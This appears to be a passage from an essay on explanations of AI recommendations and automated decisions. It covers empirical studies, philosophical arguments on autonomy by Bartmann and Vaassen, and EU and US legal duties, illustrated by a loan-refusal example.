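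People's confidence can also rise without any improvement in their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence increased over the experiment, although the explanations had not made them more accurate. Judging by its test statistics, the study had only about 27 participants.

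Explanations might even make people feel less in control. In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose a mathematical model in which reading explanations uses up mental effort. They compare a person's sense of control to a battery. Its level fluctuates randomly but changes at an average rate of *μ*₀ − *βI* − *γI*², where *I* is the amount of explanation and *μ*₀, *β* and *γ* are positive constants. If the level falls too low, the person stops engaging with the system.

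For example, if *μ*₀ is 0.02 per minute and *β* and *γ* are both 0.01, the rate is zero when the amount of explanation, *I*, is 1. Over ten minutes, a person's sense of control grows on average by about 13 per cent when *I* is 0.5 and shrinks by about 33 per cent when *I* is 2. The model predicts that people who get more explanation will give up sooner, and that those with better working memory will last longer.

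Margondai and Mouloua tested the model in computer simulations, not on people. The simulations cannot show that explanations reduce anyone's sense of control, because that effect is built into the model. The model also implies, oddly, that the average sense of control among people who never get an explanation grows without limit. Its predictions would still be worth testing, and researchers could do so by asking people every half-minute how much control they feel while using a system. But even correct predictions would concern only a feeling, and Marta can feel in control while an airline's payment determines which flight she sees.

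### What people say they want

People may want explanations even if these do not improve their choices. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three imaginary, equally accurate kinds of AI. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its decisions. The second gave truthful explanations, but its reasoning could feel foreign to people. The third also gave truthful explanations and was designed to reason as a thoughtful, informed person would.

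About 87 per cent of participants could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the AI that reasoned like a person. But a clear majority preferred it for only five of the 16 uses the researchers asked about, including advice on moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. Participants were most likely to have no preference when the AI would be forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings.

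The descriptions probably favoured the human-like AI, because few people would turn down something "thoughtful" and "informed" if it had no added drawbacks. Someone who chose it over the AI with a hidden process may have wanted human reasoning, or may just have wanted the truth about how it worked. Comparing it with the AI that reasoned in a foreign way gives better evidence about whether people want human reasoning, but equal accuracy is a convenient assumption. It would be useful to know how many people would still choose the human-like AI for a medical decision if it made 2 per cent more mistakes.

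The survey is also hard to reconcile with the trolley experiment. In the survey, people said they want AI to reason as they do about moral dilemmas, but in the experiment, people followed moral advice just as readily when it came without reasons. People may want reasons for some purpose other than deciding whether to follow the advice, just as a patient who has already agreed to an operation may still want the surgeon to explain why it is necessary.

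For the same reason, experiments on accuracy can show whether explanations work, but not whether companies owe them to people. A car dealer who hides his commission treats a buyer dishonestly even if the buyer would have bought the same car anyway. Similarly, a company cannot defend withholding explanations just by showing that its customers choose equally well without them. But Bilgic and Mooney's method is a fair test of a company's claim that its captions help people find films they will enjoy, and of any argument that companies should explain recommendations because explanations lead to better choices.

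Bartmann expects people who know the reason for a recommendation to compare it with their own ends, though his recipe example shows that his argument does not depend on their choosing better. Researchers could test whether people make this comparison. They could tell Jonas that a service recommends a film for its long unbroken takes, wait until he decides to watch it, and then tell him that the explanation was a mistake and the film has no such takes. He should at least hesitate if he had adopted the reason, so if he watches the film anyway, he was probably relying on the recommendation itself.

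## Decisions about people and the legal duties to explain

Jonas is a user of his streaming service, because he gets a recommendation and then decides what to watch. He has no such choice when a bank turns down his loan application. There he is a decision-subject, because the system's output goes to a loan officer or straight into a letter.

Bartmann's argument is about users' own reasoning, but whether the bank lends Jonas money doesn't depend on his reasoning. Any risk of self-alienation here falls on the loan officer. Much of the law on automated decisions protects people in Jonas's position, so it needs some other justification.

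### A refused loan

Suppose Jonas wants to borrow 12,000 euros, and the bank's system scores applicants by adding up points. Everyone starts with 35. Jonas gets 24 for his monthly income of 2,400 euros (one point per 100 euros), 10 for two years in his job (five a year) and 3 for one year at his address. He loses 15 for a missed payment. His total is 57, and the bank requires at least 60.

The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score. It would help her to know that the missed payment lowered Jonas's score from 72 to 57, because she could look up the payment and might find that it was for a phone bill he was disputing. She would also want to know how often people who score 57 fail to repay, and whether the bank has tested the system on people like him.

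Jonas needs to know about the missed payment too, in case the record is wrong. If it is right, he mainly wants to know how to get the loan next time, and he can't learn that from the repayment record of other people with 57 points. It would help him more to know that he will have 65 points if he stays in the same job and flat for another year.

The bank might instead tell him that he would have got the loan with an income of 2,700 euros. This is true, but it could mislead him. If he moves to a new job at that salary, he gains three points for income and loses ten for his time in the old job, which leaves him with 50 points.

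Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommended explanations of this form to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result later. One sentence may not always do all three, as in the case of Jonas's loan. Jonas needs to know which record counted against him if he wants to contest the refusal, and which changes he could realistically make if he wants to plan.

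Response-ability.tech describes a loan applicant called Jani at the Finnish bank OP, which automates the first step of its lending. Jani phoned for an explanation, but the customer service representative read from a script that "the machine makes an overall assessment using data".

### Planning around other people's decisions

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) argues that unexplained decisions can undermine the autonomy of the people they affect, even when the decisions are accurate and fair. He imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire. No team of people and no other program would choose better. Rejected applicants can have another system consider their applications, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers to the questionnaire.

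A student who hopes to work for the government therefore cannot tell how to prepare. She might give up her role in the student union, which would have helped her, for an extra mathematics credit that makes no difference.

Vaassen defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. He starts from an account of causation on which one thing explains another if changing it, while leaving the other causes alone, changes the result or its probability. Part of a system's opacity is therefore that people don't know how to influence it, and the government cannot fix that by making GOV-1 more accurate.

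This worry differs from Bartmann's. The student knows why she dropped the union, and the decision was plainly hers, but she has no idea whether it will get her what she wants. The objections to premises 4 and 5 therefore don't undermine Vaassen's argument, because it doesn't imply that anyone is ignorant of their own reasons.

A critic could reply that the student has lost influence, not autonomy. A farmer who can't predict the rain also plans badly, but nobody thinks the weather makes her less autonomous. Vaassen rightly points out that it would be surprising if a lack of information could never undermine autonomy, but that doesn't show that it does so here. GOV-1 may differ from the weather because the government chose to use it and could investigate how it works. His case also seems stronger because GOV-1 controls every government job, whereas a graduate applying to forty private employers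 with different systems can try another if one rejects her.

People can also need information about decisions they can't influence. *What we informationally owe each other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, distinguishes the ability to act effectively on one's values from the ability to work out what to think and feel about one's situation. If Jonas learned that the bank marks down everyone in his postcode, he couldn't do much about it, but he would stop thinking of himself as bad with money.

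Vaassen thinks people need to know only about robust patterns in how institutions decide, meaning patterns that hold for most applicants in most circumstances. It is worth knowing that almost nobody gets a job without a university degree, but not that a Twitter handle without numerals slightly helps only women with a particular kind of law degree. Researchers can look for robust patterns from outside, without understanding the program.

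The student needs this information years before GOV-1 produces any output about her, so a general description published in advance would help her more than a detailed rejection letter. Bartmann asks for the standard behind a particular recommendation, so Vaassen's argument supports something close to the opposite. Jonas, too, would have gained most from seeing the bank's table of points before he applied.

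Vaassen acknowledges that publishing criteria has drawbacks. If attending an expensive private university improves people's chances, announcing this mainly helps those who can afford to go. If GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, students may join just to say they are members, and membership will stop being a sign that someone can argue. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts who have to justify themselves to everyone may stop using reasons that only experts can appreciate, and Vaassen applies this argument to automated systems.

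How serious these drawbacks are depends on the criterion. A bank can safely publish that it gives five points for each year in a job, because holding down a job is hard to fake. If it also gave points for applying during office hours, publishing that would lead people to apply during those hours just to get the points.

### What decision-makers owe

The bank may also have duties to Jonas that don't depend on his plans. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant argue that automated decision-making sometimes violates duties of consideration, which decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. They think these violations weigh heavily against opaque systems. The duties are partly practical and partly epistemic. On the epistemic side, the paper discusses accuracy, available evidence that is ignored, and evidence that it would be morally wrong to use.

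If Jonas's file contains a letter from the phone company admitting its mistake about his bill, and the scoring system cannot read letters, the bank has ignored evidence and has not properly considered his application. It has wronged him even if he never applies for a loan again.

But giving Jonas an explanation would not put this right. The bank could meet its duty by having the loan officer read the letter, without telling Jonas anything about the score, and admitting that it had ignored the letter would not count as considering it. Duties of consideration therefore seem to support explanations for the bank's staff and for auditors more directly than for applicants. These duties apply equally to a loan officer who doesn't open the file, so they need not hold machines to a stricter standard than people.

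Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity in principle erodes the autonomy of the people concerned, but argues that a lack of explanations can sometimes be justified. He is replying to those who think leaving important decisions unexplained attacks people's dignity. He wants more flexible requirements, partly because opaque systems are often the most efficient way to distribute goods and services.

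Suppose 1,000 people who would repay their loans apply to a bank. A scoring rule that anyone can read would refuse 80 of them, and an opaque system would refuse 50. Thirty more people would get loans under the opaque system, but the 50 it refuses wouldn't know what to do next. Someone about to apply, not knowing whether they would be refused, could reasonably prefer the opaque system.

Lara seems right about a case like this, but the case assumes that the opaque system is more accurate, which the bank would have to show. Even with the opaque system, the bank could give a partial explanation by publishing the robust patterns that Vaassen has in mind, and it could have a person review refusals. That review would probably help the 50 people refused by mistake more than an explanation would.

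### The European rules

European Union law has separate rules for users and for people who are the subject of decisions. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks.

| Rule | Who can rely on it | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Users of online platforms | Terms and conditions must set out "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" |
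| DSA, Article 38 | Users of very large platforms and search engines | At least one option for each recommender system "which is not based on profiling" |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to automated decisions | "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and envisaged consequences for them |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People subject to automated decisions | A right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" with legal or similarly significant effects |
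| AI Act, Article 86 | People subject to decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken" |

Article 27 seems at first to match Bartmann's position closely. The main parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user, and must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform therefore has to give some account of its standard as well as list its inputs.

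However, the platform gives this account in its terms and conditions, which are the same for every user and every item. A user could learn from them that a video site ranks mainly by expected watch time, but not why a particular video came first. Such an account is close to a statement of what the system maximises, so it does not identify any feature of a video that a user could adopt as a reason to watch it.

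The DSA also defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public at their request. This covers YouTube, TikTok and online marketplaces, but probably not a streaming service that licenses its films itself. Article 27 therefore probably doesn't require Marta's service to tell her anything about how it ranks films.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests. The article doesn't require any explanation, but it can have a similar effect. A platform can comply by offering a feed with the newest posts first, and everyone who uses such a feed knows how it ranks posts, though few people think a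 post is good because it is new. A platform could also comply by ranking posts by overall popularity, which may be just as hard to understand as a personal feed.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has begun to enforce these duties. In February 2026 it opened proceedings against the online shop Shein, partly over whether the shop discloses the main parameters of its recommender systems and offers an easily accessible option for recommendations without profiling.

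The Commission's boldest action under the DSA so far concerns harmful recommendations rather than explanations. In November 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the DSA by drawing people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators thought TikTok had failed to analyse these risks properly or to set suitable safeguards. TikTok can still respond, and faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue if the Commission confirms the finding. An explanation would be a poor remedy here, because a teenager who learned that the feed chooses sad videos based on what she has watched would still be shown them.

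### The Dutch case over Meta's feeds

The most detailed rulings on these articles come from the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, a few weeks before an election, because Facebook and Instagram made it hard to choose a feed without profiling and kept switching people back to the profiled one. According to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), the group argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

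On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option directly and easily accessible, and to keep a user's choice when they move around the app or close it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's view that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". Meta had argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri notes that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to comply.

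Meta appealed, and a court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4 per cent of users were not due to see them until mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 10 March in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). By then, Meta had stopped contesting in that appeal that it had broken the DSA, but it still disagreed and said it would pursue the point in full proceedings.

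The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from 5 to 10 million euros. At 100,000 euros a day, Meta would have reached the old limit in 50 days, and the judges thought this too weak an incentive. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small "v" beside the "For You" label did not make the other feed easy enough to find on iPhones, because the judges thought people would recognise the symbol for a drop-down menu.

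Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) reported that Meta now seemed to be complying with all the orders. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the Commission has not officially interpreted what Article 27 requires of such controls.

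The District Court objected that Meta kept overriding people's choice of feed, which violates what Enoch calls sovereignty. This concern with autonomy differs slightly from Bartmann's. Meta could comply with every order without explaining a single post, and people who keep the personalised feed know no more about it than before. They can now leave it without Meta switching them back, though Fabbri wonders how many will.

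### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR lets companies make significant decisions about a person entirely by machine only if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. An introductory recital also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals are not binding, and lawyers have argued for years about whether the right exists.

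Vaassen cites a 2017 article in which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR gave people only a vague right to know that a company uses automated decisions and what "logic" underlies them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and her colleagues added that companies did not have to tell people which records had most influenced a decision, such as Jonas's missed payment.

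Companies could also deny that they had made a decision. CIPL (2024), a think tank on information policy, describes how a German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA refused to say, citing trade secrets, and argued that it had only helped prepare the lender's decision. The bank didn't have the formula, so the applicant risked getting no explanation from either company. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

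The EU Court of Justice settled much of the argument about explanations on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check indicated the customer could not afford it. The Court held that people in this position can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot comply by sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the calculation. The company might comply by telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

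This rule comes closer than any other European rule to giving people the standard behind a particular output. Jonas could expect to learn which of his data the bank used and how they led to the refusal. The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation, because a plausible story about his income would not describe the principles the bank applied. If nobody can read the bank's model, the bank may only be able to offer an approximation, and the judgment doesn't settle how good it has to be.

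A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. Companies can therefore no longer refuse just by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA did, though people may still wait a long time for an answer.

This right has a narrow scope. A film recommendation hardly affects anyone the way a legal decision does, so the right doesn't help Marta. It may not help Jonas either, if a person really made the decision. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes a "traffic light" system in which a bank's model immediately approves or rejects the clear cases and analysts review the unclear ones. With 57 points, Jonas might well be among the unclear cases. Data protection authorities say that a token human check doesn't count, but if an analyst seriously considered his file and still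 refused him, the decision was not solely automated.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would rewrite Article 22 as a list of permitted automated decisions. They would also make clear that a company can treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would make it easier for lenders to automate their decisions, so the right to an explanation would matter to more people.

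### The AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make using a system's output. It applies to listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. Jonas could ask the bank for an explanation even if an analyst had refused him, and April, whom a hiring system ranked low, could ask Herbert's company for one. Vaassen had criticised the original proposal because it required transparency towards organisations that use AI but not towards the people they decide about. Lawmakers added the right to an explanation later.

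It's unclear how much of the standard people will get. The bank could describe the system's role by writing that it produced a score, which an analyst then considered. That would be true of every applicant. But the "main elements of the decision taken" must presumably include the grounds for refusing Jonas, such as the missed payment. If courts read the phrase that way, Article 86 will give him roughly what the Court of Justice's judgment gives people whose applications no human considered.

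Loan applicants also may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal covered the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 86 itself. A bank could therefore argue that during a postponement there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to.

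### American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for the reasons. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. Britain is moving away from rules like Article 22, and a proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) calls for it to adopt a similar right to reasons for refused credit.

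Under the American rule, people get reasons for a particular decision without having to show that a machine made it alone. But the reasons depend on how the lender picks them. The official commentary lets a lender compare an applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants, and name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Jonas's points could compare with those of each group as follows.

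| Factor | Jonas | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 24 | 22 | 28 |
| Time in job | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Time at address | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −10 | −3 |

He falls furthest short on time at his address (by 6 points) when compared with people who just qualified, but on missed payments (by 12 points) when compared with all applicants. Lenders usually give several reasons, so both would probably appear in his letter, but a lender that gave only one could truthfully give either.

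The letter may also leave out which way a factor counted. According to the same commentary, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant has lived there for too short a time. Jonas could probably guess that, but he would find it harder to guess what to do about "number of accounts", since a lender might want him to have more or fewer.
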